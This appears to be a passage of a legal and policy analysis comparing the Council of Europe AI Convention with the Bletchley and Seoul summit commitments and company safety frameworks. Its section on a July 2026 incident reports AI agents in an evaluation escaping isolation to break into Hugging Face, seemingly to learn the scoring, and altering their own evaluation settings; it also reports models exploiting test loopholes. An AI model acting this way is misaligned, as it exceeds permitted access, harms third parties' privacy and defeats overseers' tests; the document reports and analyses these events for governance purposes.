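| Classified system of an intelligence service | State may leave it out, but human rights law applies | Left out |
| Commercial frontier model that an army also uses | Civilian uses included, military uses excluded | Included |
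| Frontier model that only the developer's staff use | Unclear | Left out |
| Frontier model under test before release | Exempt, unless the test could interfere with rights | Probably included if the company intends to release it |

States unsurprisingly left out military and classified systems, and they have discussed military AI at separate conferences since 2023. The omission of internal systems is harder to justify. The Seoul ministers worried about models that evade human oversight, and a model can do that inside the company that built it, before its release.

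### The Hugging Face break-in of July 2026

In July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was testing in a cybersecurity evaluation broke into Hugging Face, a platform where developers share AI models. An August 2026 report by METR, an independent evaluator, *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration...*, found that about 700 agents had joined the attack although they were supposed to be isolated, and that their main motive seemed to be learning how the scoring worked.

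If the Convention had been in force and the United States had been a Party, the American government would have had to "address" the risks from OpenAI's activities by whichever route it had declared, because OpenAI is a private company. The national security exception would not have done much to remove that duty, since a company that tests its own product is not protecting national security merely because the test concerns hacking. That might be different if an intelligence agency had commissioned the test.

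The research exemption would probably not apply if the agents ran on a model that OpenAI had already released. An unreleased model is a harder case, because the exemption would then depend on whether OpenAI carried out the test "in such a way" that it had the potential to interfere with human rights.

Breaking into Hugging Face very probably had the potential to interfere with human rights. The platform holds its users' accounts and unpublished work, so a break-in puts their privacy at risk. Privacy is a right under the UN's International Covenant on Civil and Political Rights, which the United States has ratified. It does not matter whether the agents read anyone's personal data, because the clause requires only a potential for interference.

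OpenAI's lawyers could reply that the clause refers to human rights, democracy "and" the rule of law, and that a break-in at a technology company does not threaten democracy. But paragraph 25 of the Explanatory Report uses "or" when describing the same idea, and the clause would hardly ever apply if a test had to endanger all three.

The better reply is that the company meant to keep the agents isolated, so the test as designed threatened nobody. This is a reasonable argument about blame but a weak one about scope, because the clause concerns how a developer carries out a test, and this test allowed the agents to reach other people's computers. Foreseeability could still matter if "potential" means a danger that someone could have recognised beforehand. The Los Angeles Times reported in November 2026 that California had sued OpenAI, alleging that the attack was a foreseeable result of inadequate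 safeguards; if the allegation is correct, the reply fails on that reading too.

The testing clause would therefore remove the evaluation's exemption. The United States would then have to address the risk, but it could try to do so using only existing computer crime law and voluntary standards for isolating agents. The clause is also hard to apply, because a test is exempt only if it is well isolated, and a regulator cannot check that without inspecting tests that may turn out to be exempt.

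The Seoul statement describes this danger much more precisely. Ministers called the circumvention of safeguards a form of severe risk and acknowledged the need to prevent the "misalignment" of highly capable agents. The United States endorsed the statement. But the sentence in which ministers accepted a role in setting up frameworks does not cover the model if it was unreleased and meant only for internal use. Hugging Face and its users also have no claim against anyone under the statement.

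A related event may fall outside the Convention. By OpenAI's account, which the writer Zvi Mowshowitz quoted in November 2026, five agents also interfered with the company's own research computers on 19 July and changed the settings of their evaluation. If no outsider's data was at risk, that test had little potential to interfere with anyone's rights, and the research exemption would probably apply. People worried about losing control of AI may find this the more alarming of the two events.

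## What the Convention requires of states

A Party to the Convention would have to build seven principles into its law and practice, give people a way to challenge AI systems that significantly affect their rights, manage the risks of those systems, and have an independent body check its compliance. Almost all of these duties have a qualifier that leaves part of the decision to the government.

### The seven principles

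Articles 7 to 13 contain the principles. Under Article 6 each Party must implement them in a manner appropriate to its own legal system. The wording of the Convention ranges from a fairly firm duty to an invitation:

| Principle | What each Party must do | How firm it is |
|---|---|---|
| Transparency and oversight (Article 8) | Have measures "to ensure" that adequate requirements are in place | Firm, but the requirements vary with context and risk |
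| Accountability and responsibility (Article 9) | Have measures "to ensure" both | Firm |
| Privacy and personal data (Article 11) | Have measures "to ensure" their protection | Firm, but mostly refers back to existing law |
| Dignity and autonomy (Article 7) | Have measures "to respect" both | Firm wording, very broad subject |
| Equality and non-discrimination (Article 10) | Have measures "with a view to ensuring" respect for equality | An aim more than a result |
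| Reliability (Article 12) | Take measures "to promote" it, "as appropriate" | Weak |
| Safe innovation (Article 13) | "Is called upon to enable" supervised test environments | An invitation |

Even the firm principles only require a state to have suitable measures. The plainest wording, "Each Party shall ensure", appears only twice in the Convention, in the provisions on procedural safeguards and on the independence of oversight bodies. "Seek to ensure", as in Article 5, is weaker.

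The firmness of a principle's verb is an imperfect guide to how much the principle adds. Article 11 has a firm verb, but according to the Explanatory Report it does not require any particular privacy rules. Article 8 may add more. The Explanatory Report suggests that authorities could list the factors a system uses when it makes or informs a decision, especially in fields such as healthcare, immigration and criminal justice. They may balance this openness against trade secrets and national security, and the report accepts that even a system's designers often cannot trace how it reached a result.

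Article 9 calls for clear lines of responsibility, so that a harmful decision can be traced back to a person or organisation. Under Article 10, Parties undertake to work against structural and historical inequalities as well as to prohibit unequal treatment. The commentary lists several sources of bias, including developers' assumptions, unrepresentative data and officials who trust a machine's output too readily.

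The principle of dignity has less practical content in the final text than in the 2020 feasibility study, which proposed that people should in principle be able to refuse a decision by an AI system when it could significantly affect their lives. Stoyanova points out that the official commentary on Article 7 refers to people having control over AI's effects on them but does not mention a right to refuse.

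### Remedies and safeguards

Article 14 obliges a Party to provide accessible and effective remedies for human rights violations, but only "to the extent remedies are required by its international obligations". That clause creates no remedy where a state did not already owe one. The practical additions are in the second paragraph, under which states must have measures to:

- document relevant information about systems that could significantly affect human rights, and give it to authorised bodies and, where appropriate, to the people affected;
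- make that information sufficient for those people to contest a decision that the system made or "substantially informed", and sometimes the use of the system itself;
- give people an effective way to complain to a competent authority.

These duties matter because a person who gets a refusal letter may not know that software played a part in the decision, and it is hard to appeal without some account of how the software worked.

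Each Party decides for itself what counts as a "significant" effect and when a system has "substantially informed" a decision. Stoyanova objects that the significance threshold splits violations into two tiers, whereas human rights law requires a remedy even for minor interferences and varies only how thorough the procedure must be. Under Article 21 the Convention cannot reduce anyone's existing rights, so a person with a minor complaint keeps those rights but may gain no new ones. The complaint clause itself doesn't contain the word "significantly". The commentary applies the threshold to all of the article's new duties, but a complainant could reply that the commentary is not authoritative.

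Article 15 adds two safeguards. Where an AI system significantly affects human rights, each Party "shall ensure" effective procedural guarantees under existing applicable law. The Explanatory Report gives human review, before or after the decision, as an example. Each Party must also "seek to ensure", as appropriate, that people who interact with an AI system know they are not dealing with a human. This duty is intended to cover cases such as a chatbot on a government website, but not police operations that a notice would defeat or situations where the use of AI is obvious.

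The first draft of the treaty gave individuals the right to see the relevant records, to have a human review a decision, and to know when they were dealing with AI. The final text replaces these rights with duties on the state. In most countries, a person would therefore need a national law implementing Article 14 before they could rely on it in a complaint.

### Risk management and bans

Article 16 requires Parties to have measures to identify, assess, prevent and mitigate AI risks to human rights, democracy and the rule of law. These measures must take account of a system's intended use and the severity and probability of its effects. They must apply throughout the system's life and include monitoring and written records. They must also provide for considering the views of the people whose rights are at stake, and for testing a system before first use and after significant changes, but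 these two requirements apply only "where appropriate".

Governments can choose who assesses the risks of AI systems. According to the commentary, a state could sort AI uses into risk classes by regulation, require operators to assess their own systems, or do both. It may also require operators' assessments only for certain categories of system. Testing may include access for independent auditors, but the Convention does not require it.

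Article 16 also requires each Party to "assess the need for a moratorium or ban or other appropriate measures" for uses it considers incompatible with human rights, democracy or the rule of law. Each government decides whether a use is incompatible, and may then choose a milder response than a ban. The first draft went much further, with one category of systems to ban outright and another to ban if nothing else would reduce the risk. The negotiators removed both categories very early, and Stoyanova could not document why because the talks were confidential.

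The remaining duty is procedural, but it has some force. A minister who officially declared a use of AI incompatible with human rights would find it hard to defend letting it continue, and other human rights law would usually forbid it anyway. A government that wants to avoid a ban would therefore find it easier never to make that finding.

### The HUDERIA method

The Council of Europe has published a method for the kind of assessment that Article 16 requires. It is called HUDERIA, short for a human rights, democracy and rule of law impact assessment, and grew out of a proposal by the Alan Turing Institute, Britain's national institute for data science and AI. Public bodies and companies can both use it. The Council of Europe's *HUDERIA Methodology and Model* (2026) sets out four elements:

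1. **Context-based risk analysis.** The project team describes the system's purpose, its data and the people it may affect. It then looks for risk factors in the setting where the system will operate, in its design and in the way people will use it. The team makes a first estimate of each possible impact by scale (how serious it is), scope (how many people it affects and for how long), reversibility and probability.
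2. **Stakeholder engagement.** The team works out who is most at risk and least able to influence the project. Members consider how their own backgrounds may limit what they notice, then decide how to consult the people affected.
3. **Risk and impact assessment.** The team examines how each harm could come about and rates the four variables again in more detail. It also considers cumulative effects, such as those of several systems acting on the same group.
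4. **Mitigation plan.** The team tries first to avoid a harm, then to reduce it, then to restore people to their earlier position, and only as a last resort to compensate them. It assigns responsibility for each measure and considers access to remedies.

The first element ends with a triage, which includes "zero questions" such as whether existing tools would solve the problem better than AI. A team can stop after the triage if the system is unlikely to have any real impact, or if it abandons the system as incompatible with human rights. Teams that go ahead should repeat the assessment as the system or its surroundings change.

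HUDERIA has no fixed formula for combining the four ratings, so teams may use numbers, a matrix or judgement. It advises them to take seriously both grave effects on a few people and slight effects on many. The flexibility makes the method usable for very different systems, but two careful teams could rate the same system differently, and a team that wants its project to go ahead could easily rate the risks leniently.

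No state has to use HUDERIA, even after ratifying the Convention. The 2026 edition describes it as non-binding and "not a means for implementing the Framework Convention". Its official standing is a little unclear. The same edition says that the Committee of Ministers approved the methodology in February 2025 and the more detailed risk analysis resources a year later. But in the formal decision on those resources, the Council of Europe's *HUDERIA Model* (2026), the ministers' deputies only "took note" of them. In 2026, a successor committee was due to develop the detailed materials on consulting stakeholders.

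The Council of Europe has been encouraging people to use HUDERIA. It launched a training academy and a platform for practitioners on 16 June 2025, according to Digital Policy Alert's *Council of Europe launched HUDERIA Methodology for risk and impact assessment*. The Council of Europe's *HUDERIA Platform II Advances Practical Approaches to AI Risk and Governance* (2026) reports that experts and practitioners met in Strasbourg on 12 and 13 February 2026 to discuss putting the method into practice. The meeting was held under the Chatham House Rule, which bars participants from revealing who said what. Such discussions can improve the method, but they cannot replace a published trial on a real system, which would show whether HUDERIA changes what an agency decides to build.

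### Supervision without a court

Article 26 requires each Party to set up or designate at least one mechanism to oversee compliance. The mechanism must act independently and impartially, with the powers, expertise and resources it needs. A state can use an existing data protection authority or equality body. According to the Explanatory Report, a state can also place the function inside a government body if the overseers have enough distance from the people they supervise.

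Stoyanova notes that the commentary mentions distance from the executive and the legislature but not from companies, which may influence the technical standards for their own products. She also shows that the role of these bodies shrank during the negotiations. The first draft provided for national supervisory authorities and a procedure that could lead to a ban, but the final text has neither. The Convention also does not link these bodies to the complaints process in Article 14. By contrast, the Council of Europe's updated data protection convention provides for authorities that can rule on violations, impose sanctions and take part in court cases.

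Article 24 requires each Party to report within two years of joining, and periodically after that, on how it applies the treaty to public authorities and addresses the risks from companies. Even if the Convention entered into force in April 2027, the earliest date still possible, the first reports might not arrive until April 2029.

The reports go to the Conference of the Parties. Under Article 23 the Conference can discuss problems, recommend how to interpret the Convention, hold public hearings and help settle disputes. Its recommendations are not binding, though the drafters expected Parties to take them into account in good faith. The Convention sets no timetable for the Conference's meetings. The Conference cannot fine a government or hear a complaint from an individual. Its members are the governments under review, so they may hesitate to criticise a practice they follow themselves.

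### An example: the Dutch SyRI system

SyRI, short for "system risk indication" in Dutch, was a government system for finding possible welfare and tax fraud. Public agencies could ask the social affairs ministry to run it on a particular area. It combined as many as 17 categories of personal data, including data on work, housing, debts and health insurance, and flagged people who might deserve investigation. The ministry kept the risk model secret and was not legally required to tell people that SyRI had flagged them.

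A group of civil society organisations sued, and the district court in The Hague ruled on 5 February 2020 that the legislation violated Article 8 of the European Convention on Human Rights, which protects the right to private life. The judges accepted that the state may fight fraud and may use new technology to do so, but they found the system too opaque and the safeguards too weak to justify such a large intrusion. They also saw a risk of discrimination, because agencies had used SyRI only in so-called problem districts. The government did not appeal.

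If the AI Convention had bound the Netherlands at the time, the government's lawyers might first have argued that SyRI was not an AI system. They told the court that it compared data using a simple decision tree, and the Convention's definition does not cover simpler software that follows rules written entirely by people. The judges could not check this account because the government would not disclose the model. Residents relying on Article 14 would have faced the same problem, because its information duties apply only to AI systems. An oversight body with access to the model could have settled the question, which is a good reason to give such bodies strong powers.

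If SyRI did count as AI, the principles would have helped unevenly:

- **Dignity (Article 7)** would have supported an argument against treating residents as mere data points, but it gave them no right to opt out.
- **Transparency (Article 8)** would have put pressure on the ministry to explain which factors led to a flag. The ministry could have replied that publishing them would help fraudsters.
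- **Accountability (Article 9)** would have required clear responsibility among the agencies that shared the work.
- **Equality (Article 10)** would have required measures against bias in choosing poor districts, though discrimination law already applied.
- **Privacy (Article 11)** would have added almost nothing to the human rights and data protection law that the court used.
- **Reliability (Article 12)** might have led the ministry to check how often SyRI flagged innocent people, but the duty is only to promote reliability.
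- **Safe innovation (Article 13)** would have offered the residents nothing directly.

Article 14 would probably have helped the most. The ministry would have had to document the system and give the information to authorised bodies, and residents would have had a way to complain. But the article requires the information needed to contest a decision only where a system made or substantially informed that decision. SyRI produced a flag, and officials then investigated. If they stopped someone's benefit, the ministry could have argued that the decision rested on the officials' findings. The resident would have answered, reasonably, that there would have been no investigation without the flag. The Convention leaves the Dutch government to define what counts as "substantially informed".

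The safeguards in Article 15 look less useful. Officials already reviewed the flagged cases, so a general requirement of human review would have changed little. SyRI processed residents' files without their involvement, so the duty to notify people who interact with an AI system would not have covered them.

Article 16 would have required the ministry, or another part of the state, to consider the risks to residents' rights and keep records of the assessment. Officials who used HUDERIA properly would have identified the right concerns early. The Council of Europe gives the example of a system that allocates public benefits, to which people on low incomes may be heavily exposed. But EU data protection law already required an assessment of high-risk data processing. A ban was also unlikely, because a government that defended SyRI in court is unlikely to have found it incompatible with human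 rights beforehand.

Supervision under the Convention would have given the residents some indirect help but no ruling. An independent body under Article 26 could have examined SyRI, though the Convention does not require that body to have the power to stop the system. The Dutch report under Article 24 might have mentioned SyRI, and other governments could have commented at the Conference of the Parties under Article 23.

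The Convention would therefore have given the residents more information and earlier chances to object. The summit texts would have helped them much less. The Netherlands joined the Bletchley Declaration, so a campaigner could have cited its language on fairness and privacy to a minister, but the declaration creates no complaints process and no duty to explain a system to anyone. The summit texts also focus on frontier AI, which is very different from a fraud detection system that may have been a decision tree.

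### Whether general duties are weak duties

Critics say the Convention's duties are too general to enforce, and the European Data Protection Supervisor has similarly warned of uneven application. The drafting history supports the critics, since negotiators removed specific rights and risk levels and left each government to define the key thresholds. Stoyanova also finds the official commentary on Article 4, which sets out the general human rights duty, so confusing that she infers the drafters were unsure, or could not agree, how demanding the duty should be.

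Yet she argues that a more abstract treaty need not be weaker. She mainly compares the Convention with the EU's AI Act, whose strictest rules for permitted systems apply to those it classifies as high-risk. A system that helps officials examine asylum claims can avoid that classification if, for example, it performs only a "narrow procedural task", even though the final decision may change someone's life. The Convention's general duties do not depend on such a classification.

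This is a good argument against assuming that detailed rules always protect people better, but it does not show that general rules work. The Convention's most useful provisions, Articles 14 and 15, also set a threshold with the word "significantly", as Stoyanova herself complains. The AI Act would probably have been stricter on SyRI, because it always treats a system that profiles people as high-risk if the system falls in a listed sensitive area, such as public benefits.

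Her other argument, that courts will use the Convention's principles to interpret human rights law, is stronger. The SyRI judgment shows how this can happen. Article 8 of the European Convention on Human Rights protects "private and family life" and does not mention algorithms. The Dutch judges interpreted it using principles of EU data protection law, such as transparency and collecting no more data than necessary. This allowed them to apply a very general right to rule against a detailed piece of legislation.

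The AI Convention has no court of its own, so much of its enforcement depends on whether national judges will apply it directly. Its general wording is a lesser obstacle. The European Convention on Human Rights is also worded generally, but it has its own court, and national judges are used to applying it.

The World Health Organization's framework convention on tobacco control obliges states to adopt effective measures against smoke in indoor public places. In 2014 the Dutch Supreme Court held that this duty was precise enough to override a national exemption for small cafés. A judge could treat the AI Convention's duty to provide an effective complaints route in the same way, because the required result is reasonably clear, but that would be much harder with a duty to promote reliability "as appropriate".

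In the EU, however, the Court of Justice would have the final say, because the Union is joining in place of its member states. The court applies an international agreement directly only if the obligation is clear and precise and does not depend on further measures. A duty to "adopt or maintain measures" will often fail this test, so the critics' case is strongest in the EU, although people there can at least rely on the AI Act and data protection law. Swiss courts can also apply sufficiently precise treaty provisions directly, but people in Switzerland have no AI Act, so it matters more to them whether parliament turns the Convention's general duties into specific rights.

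## What was promised at Bletchley and Seoul and what was delivered

Governments and companies kept most of the promises that one government or company could largely carry out alone. They produced a regular scientific report and a network of testing institutes, and 12 of the 20 companies that pledged to publish a safety framework did so. But as far as the public record shows, governments never agreed on shared thresholds for severe risk, the most ambitious promise made at Seoul.

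| Promise | Who made it | Position in December 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| A shared evidence base on frontier risks | 28 countries and the EU, Bletchley | Kept, with full reports in 2025 and 2026 |
| Risk-based policies in each country | 28 countries and the EU, Bletchley | Partly kept, with very different results |
| Government testing of new models | 10 countries, the EU and leading companies, Bletchley | Partly kept, mostly case by case |
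| A network of AI safety institutes | Leaders of 10 countries and the EU, Seoul | Kept, under a new name |
| Proposals for severe-risk thresholds before the Paris summit | Ministers of 27 countries and the EU, Seoul | Apparently not kept |
| A published safety framework | 16 companies at Seoul, 4 more later | 12 of 20 have published one |

### What governments promised

At Bletchley, 28 countries and the EU set an agenda to build a shared scientific understanding of frontier risks and to each adopt "risk-based policies" suited to their own laws. The declaration published by the UK government gives examples of what those policies might include, such as transparency by developers, testing tools and public bodies with technical expertise. It sets no deadline for either part of the agenda, so a government could hardly break its commitment by moving slowly.

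The agreement on testing, which a smaller group reached on the second day, was more specific. The UK government's *Safety Testing* (2023), the chair's record of that session, lists ten countries, the EU and companies including OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Meta. Governments planned to see that outsiders tested frontier models before and after release. They also planned to pay for public testing expertise and, when they could do so securely, to share results with other countries where a model would be used. The companies accepted responsibility for safety tests but did not promise to give any government access to a model, or to delay a release until a government had finished testing. Britain wanted its new AI Safety Institute ready in time for the models due in 2024.

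In the UK government's *Seoul Statement of Intent toward International Cooperation on AI Safety Science* (2024), the leaders of ten countries and the EU declared a "shared ambition" to develop an international network of AI safety institutes. Their joint work "may include" exchanging information about models, monitoring harms and incidents, and designing evaluations. The UK government's press release, *Global leaders agree to launch first international network of AI Safety Institutes*, changed "may" to "will", a firmer commitment than the leaders had signed.

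Ministers made the most demanding promise the next day. They planned to work with companies, researchers and civil society to identify the thresholds at which frontier AI would pose severe risks, such as help with biological weapons, unless mitigated. The Australian government's copy of their statement includes the "ambition of developing proposals" before the Paris summit, less than nine months later, but ministers set no date for agreeing on them. MLex's *Nations commit to defining severe AI risk thresholds at Seoul summit* (2024) noted that China attended the ministerial talks but did not join the agreement, so even a successful outcome would not have covered Chinese developers.

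### How the company commitments work

Sixteen companies signed the Frontier AI Safety Commitments at Seoul, and four others joined later. The Emerging Technology Observatory's copy has eight numbered points, which amount to a procedure for deciding whether to build or release a model:

1. The company assesses the risks of a model before release and, "as appropriate", before and during training. It considers how people might misuse the model and how well the safeguards work.
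2. It sets thresholds at which a severe risk would be intolerable unless adequately mitigated. It explains how it chose them, gives examples, and monitors how close its models are to crossing them.
3. It describes the safeguards that will keep the risk below the thresholds. These may include changes to the model's behaviour and security for its weights, the numbers that make up a trained model and that a thief could copy.
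4. It continues development or release only if it judges that the remaining risk is below the thresholds. "In the extreme", it will not develop or deploy the model at all.
5. It publishes a framework setting all this out, reports on how it has applied the framework, and explains what part outsiders play.

Suppose a company decides that giving a novice substantial help in making a dangerous pathogen would be intolerable. Its tests show that a new model can do this. The company trains the model to refuse such requests, adds a filter and tests again. If the safeguards hold, it may release the model even though the model still has the underlying ability. If testers can easily bypass them, the company must improve the safeguards or stop.

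The company makes all of these judgements itself. Its home government may have a say in the thresholds, but only "as appropriate". The signatories accepted that "it should be possible to assess whether thresholds have been breached" but did not assign anyone to do this. They can keep commercially sensitive details from the public, although they should share more with trusted bodies such as their own governments.

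The commitments also allow companies to change their approach as the science develops, provided they announce the change and give their reasons. Some flexibility was sensible, since nobody in 2024 knew how to measure many of these risks. But this provision also lets a company weaken its framework considerably without breaking the Seoul commitments.

### The scientific report

The promise to build an evidence base has been kept best. A team under the Canadian computer scientist Yoshua Bengio published an interim report in time for Seoul and the first full *International AI Safety Report* in January 2025, shortly before the Paris summit. Two shorter updates followed later that year. Bengio, Clare and colleagues (2026) published the second full edition in February 2026, with guidance from more than 100 experts.

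Governments nominate an advisory panel for the International AI Safety Report but do not control its text. The 2026 edition lists nominees from China and every other Bletchley participant except the United States, although many American academics and companies contributed. Few other documents on AI risk have advisers nominated by China, the European Union, Saudi Arabia and Kenya. But the report makes no policy recommendations, and governments have no duty to respond to it.

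It found that models increasingly distinguish tests from real use and exploit loopholes in evaluations, so a dangerous capability could go unnoticed before release. This is a problem for the summit programme because both the Bletchley agreement on testing and the company commitments depend on such tests.

The 2026 edition is also narrower than the first. The 2025 report covered bias, privacy, copyright and environmental effects, whereas the 2026 report concentrates on risks at the frontier of AI capabilities and leaves wider concerns to others, including a UN scientific panel. This makes it less useful to governments preparing to apply the Convention, though probably more useful to those worried about biological weapons or loss of control.

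Annual publication is slow for this subject. In February, Bengio and colleagues wrote that AI agents could reliably complete some programming tasks that take a person about half an hour. By December the best models often finished software tasks that would take a skilled person a day or more.

### National policies and government testing

The record on risk-based policies is harder to judge, because Bletchley let each country choose its own. Bengio and colleagues list binding rules in the EU, South Korea and California, and voluntary guidance from China and the Association of Southeast Asian Nations. These measures are only partly a result of Bletchley, since the EU was already working on its AI Act before the summit.

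The United States first moved in the opposite direction. *From Disclosure to Self-Referential Opacity* (2026), a critical study of AI governance, cites a January 2025 executive order that revoked the previous administration's federal safety requirements. The order is an example of how easily a new government can reverse a political promise.

Government testing has gone further than the weak wording of the 2023 agreement might suggest. In late 2024 the British and American institutes published joint tests of Anthropic and OpenAI models. By 2026 the American government was also influencing release dates. *AISN #77* (Hiscott, Blair and Hendrycks, 2026), a Center for AI Safety newsletter, reports that OpenAI initially limited GPT-5.6 to "trusted partners" because the government wanted time to assess the model's capabilities. The government had earlier directed Anthropic to restrict access to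 two of its models because of their hacking abilities.

This goes beyond what companies accepted at Bletchley, but it is more a national security practice than an international one. *AISN #79* (Hiscott, Blair and Hendrycks, 2026) reported that in August the White House announced a framework for evaluating frontier models and chose not to publish it. Other countries where people use these models therefore cannot easily tell what the US government tests for. The plan at Bletchley was to share results with other countries where possible, but there is little public evidence of how often that happens.

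### The institute network

The network began work in November 2024, six months after the Seoul summit. Its members are Australia, Canada, the EU, France, Japan, Kenya, South Korea, Singapore, the United Kingdom and the United States. Germany and Italy signed the Statement of Intent but are not members in their own right. Kenya joined without having signed it.

In December 2025 the International Network of AI Safety Institutes changed its name to the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science. The UK government's *Efforts to share best practices on AI measurement and evaluations driven forward* describes the change as a "re-focus" and announces that Britain will coordinate the network. The British and American institutes had dropped "safety" from their own names earlier that year.

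The new name fairly describes the network's work. The network met in Seoul again in 2026, alongside a machine learning conference, and completed its first joint guidance at about the same time. *International evaluation best practice and open questions in AI measurement* (2026), from Britain's AI Security Institute, outlines the guidance, which is for independent evaluators and covers how to choose suitable tests, make results comparable, draw out a model's full abilities and keep proper records. The members left further work on AI agents for later.

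Shared testing methods matter because two institutes that give a model different amounts of time or different tools can reach opposite conclusions about whether it is dangerous, and any future threshold would depend on such details. But the network's methods took about two years to produce and cover only part of what leaders had in mind at Seoul. Leaders had also mentioned exchanging information about particular models and monitoring incidents, and neither features much in the network's public work.

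The network's members also want different things from it. NIST (2026), the American standards agency that houses the US institute, said in February that the institute would use the network's discussions to "advocate for U.S. interests" as well as for good measurement science. That is normal diplomacy, but it suggests the network will not independently inspect American models.

### Shared thresholds

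Governments do not appear to have published any joint proposals before the Paris summit, and they had not agreed on shared thresholds by the end of 2026. Bengio and colleagues' survey of governance initiatives mentions none. In a foreword to their report, India's technology minister, Ashwini Vaishnaw, calls the world's risk management frameworks "still immature, with limited quantitative benchmarks".

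Part of the reason is scientific. The second update to the *International AI Safety Report 2025* (2025) describes a lack of clear methods for defining an acceptable level of risk and for linking a model's capabilities to it. Politics probably mattered too, since France broadened the 2025 summit's agenda and a shared limit might have required governments to hold back their own companies.

Companies therefore set their own limits, which vary a great deal. Bengio and colleagues compare the first twelve frameworks, and five of them show how differently companies treat the highest level of risk:

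| Company | Highest level | What the company says it will do |
|---|---|---|
| Meta | Critical | Stop development |
| OpenAI | Critical | Halt further development until safeguards and security meet a set standard |
| Naver | High risk | Not deploy the system |
| Microsoft | High or critical | Carry out further review and mitigation |
| NVIDIA | Fifth of five risk scores | Complete a detailed assessment and get an independent committee's approval |

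The companies' frameworks cover different risks. Most concentrate on weapons, hacking and AI that speeds up AI research. A few also address some of the Convention's subject matter: NVIDIA includes large-scale unlawful discrimination, and Cohere includes outputs that lead to illegal discrimination. A shared threshold for biological weapons alone would have let outsiders compare the companies' decisions, which is now very difficult.

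### Who published a framework

The companies had until the Paris summit of February 2025 to publish their frameworks. METR's *Frontier AI Safety Policies* lists 12 that have done so: Amazon, Anthropic, Cohere, G42, Google DeepMind, Magic, Meta, Microsoft, Naver, NVIDIA, OpenAI and xAI. Six signatories have published nothing that qualifies: 01.AI, Inflection AI, MiniMax, Mistral AI, the Technology Innovation Institute and Zhipu AI. METR puts IBM and Samsung in between, because IBM has only summarised its existing practices and Samsung's framework is about AI that runs on devices.

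*Frontier Safety Policies for AI Emergency Preparedness in China* (2025) also counts those two as failures, bringing the total to eight out of 20. All three Chinese signatories are among the eight, but so are companies from the United States, France, South Korea and the United Arab Emirates. DeepSeek and Alibaba never signed, so the commitments do not cover some of the most important developers of open-weight models.

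The Seoul commitments built on existing practice, since Anthropic had published the first version of its policy in September 2023, before the Bletchley summit. But over half of these frameworks appeared in 2025, so the deadline probably led some companies to publish that would otherwise have done so later or not at all.

### How good the frameworks are

The most detailed assessment is *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray and colleagues, 2025), from the French non-profit SaferAI. It scored the 12 frameworks against 65 criteria adapted from industries such as aviation and nuclear power. Two researchers gave the initial scores, from 0% for a subject the company does not mention to 100% for exemplary treatment, and two others checked them for consistency. Firm promises scored higher than phrases such as "we may consider".

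Anthropic came first with 34% and OpenAI second with 33%. Cohere came last with 8%, and the median was 18%. The researchers also calculated what an imaginary company would score if it copied the best existing practice on every criterion. It would get 54%, three times the median:

| Area | Best company | Median | Best practice on every criterion |
|---|---|---|---|
| Identifying risks | OpenAI, 32% | 16% | 47% |
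| Analysing and evaluating risks | OpenAI, 28% | 17% | 39% |
| Treating risks | Anthropic, 41% | 21% | 54% |
| Governance | Anthropic, 49% | 20% | 75% |

The benchmark is much stricter than the Seoul commitments, and Stelling and colleagues call it aspirational, so these scores do not mean that companies kept only 18% of their promises. The researchers assessed only what companies had written, so a careful company with a short document would score badly. SaferAI helped G42 write its framework, which came third with 24%, though the researchers disclose this and publish their reasoning for every score.

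Some of the detailed results bear directly on the commitments. Ten of the 12 companies scored at least 50% for having a procedure to decide whether to continue with a model, which the Seoul text requires. But all 12 scored below 25% on defining how much risk they would accept in terms that outsiders could check, so many companies have described how they will decide without saying clearly what would make them stop. Plans for preventing a loss of control over AI were weaker still, with a median score of 6%, partly because nobody yet knows how to prevent it reliably.

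Independent checks within companies are also rare. Seven companies scored zero for internal audit, and only Anthropic clearly described an executive role in charge of risk. At most companies, outsiders have to trust the people who want to release a model to judge its dangers fairly.

An earlier set of promises gives some idea of whether companies do what they say. *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?* (2025) scored 16 companies on eight pledges from 2023, using what they had made public. The average was 53%, and OpenAI scored highest with 83.3%. For protecting model weights, which is also part of the Seoul commitments, the average was only 17%, and 11 companies scored zero. Companies have good reasons not to describe their security in detail, so a zero may reflect secrecy instead of poor protection, and outsiders cannot tell which. In its summary of the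 *Second key update* (2025), the Australian government also calls such commitments difficult to verify.

### What companies changed later

Stelling and colleagues found that xAI and Google DeepMind had weakened parts of their frameworks during 2025 without clearly explaining why. In February xAI had promised that outside experts would test its safeguards and that it would notify law enforcement immediately in certain cases. By August it said only that it "may" do these things. It also removed specific capability thresholds from its draft. Grok 4, which xAI had released in July, exceeded those thresholds in tests of its hacking ability.

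Google DeepMind replaced several precise terms in its framework with vaguer ones. One version defined a danger level partly by whether AI doubled the pace of AI research compared with 2020–2024, but the next referred only to "historical rates". When deciding whether to release a model, the company could now also consider how much risk it would add compared with competitors' models. These changes weakened the framework, but Google DeepMind covered more kinds of risk than any other company.

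These changes probably conflict with the Seoul commitments, mainly because the companies did not properly explain them and less because they weakened the frameworks. The commitments let companies change their frameworks on the one condition that they give reasons.

Anthropic made a larger change and did explain it. The company had originally committed to pausing development or delaying release whenever its safety measures fell behind its models. In February 2026 it removed the unilateral pledge to pause. According to *Silent Revision* (2026), a study of undisclosed changes to such frameworks, Anthropic promises in the later wording to delay as needed "until and unless we no longer believe we have a significant lead". The study also found that Anthropic had dropped a commitment to delete model weights in some circumstances. The company's announcement mentioned removing hard unilateral commitments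 in general but did not mention this one.

Anthropic says its revised commitments are more realistic and still difficult to meet. The argument has some force, since a pause by the most cautious company may achieve little if a rival releases an equally dangerous model a month later. But in Seoul the companies promised not to develop or deploy a model if they could not bring its risk below the threshold, and they made no exception for competition. Anthropic would seem to break that promise if it relied on its new condition, unless it also redefined which risks it considered intolerable.

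Companies now change their policies so often that checking them takes substantial work. METR's *Published company policies* lists four versions of Anthropic's policy from September 2023 to May 2025 and another five since February 2026.

### Whether speed was worth the lack of force

Supporters of voluntary pledges can argue that pledges produce results faster than treaties. An interim scientific report came out six months after Bletchley, and 12 companies had published frameworks within about two years of that summit. The Convention is still not in force. A treaty on frontier AI begun in November 2023 would very probably still be under negotiation.

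This argument works best for tasks that did not require difficult agreements between governments. Britain could set up an institute with its own money, and Anthropic could publish a policy whenever it liked. When governments needed to agree on how much risk was too much, the voluntary route produced no limit either, even though it did not require ratification.

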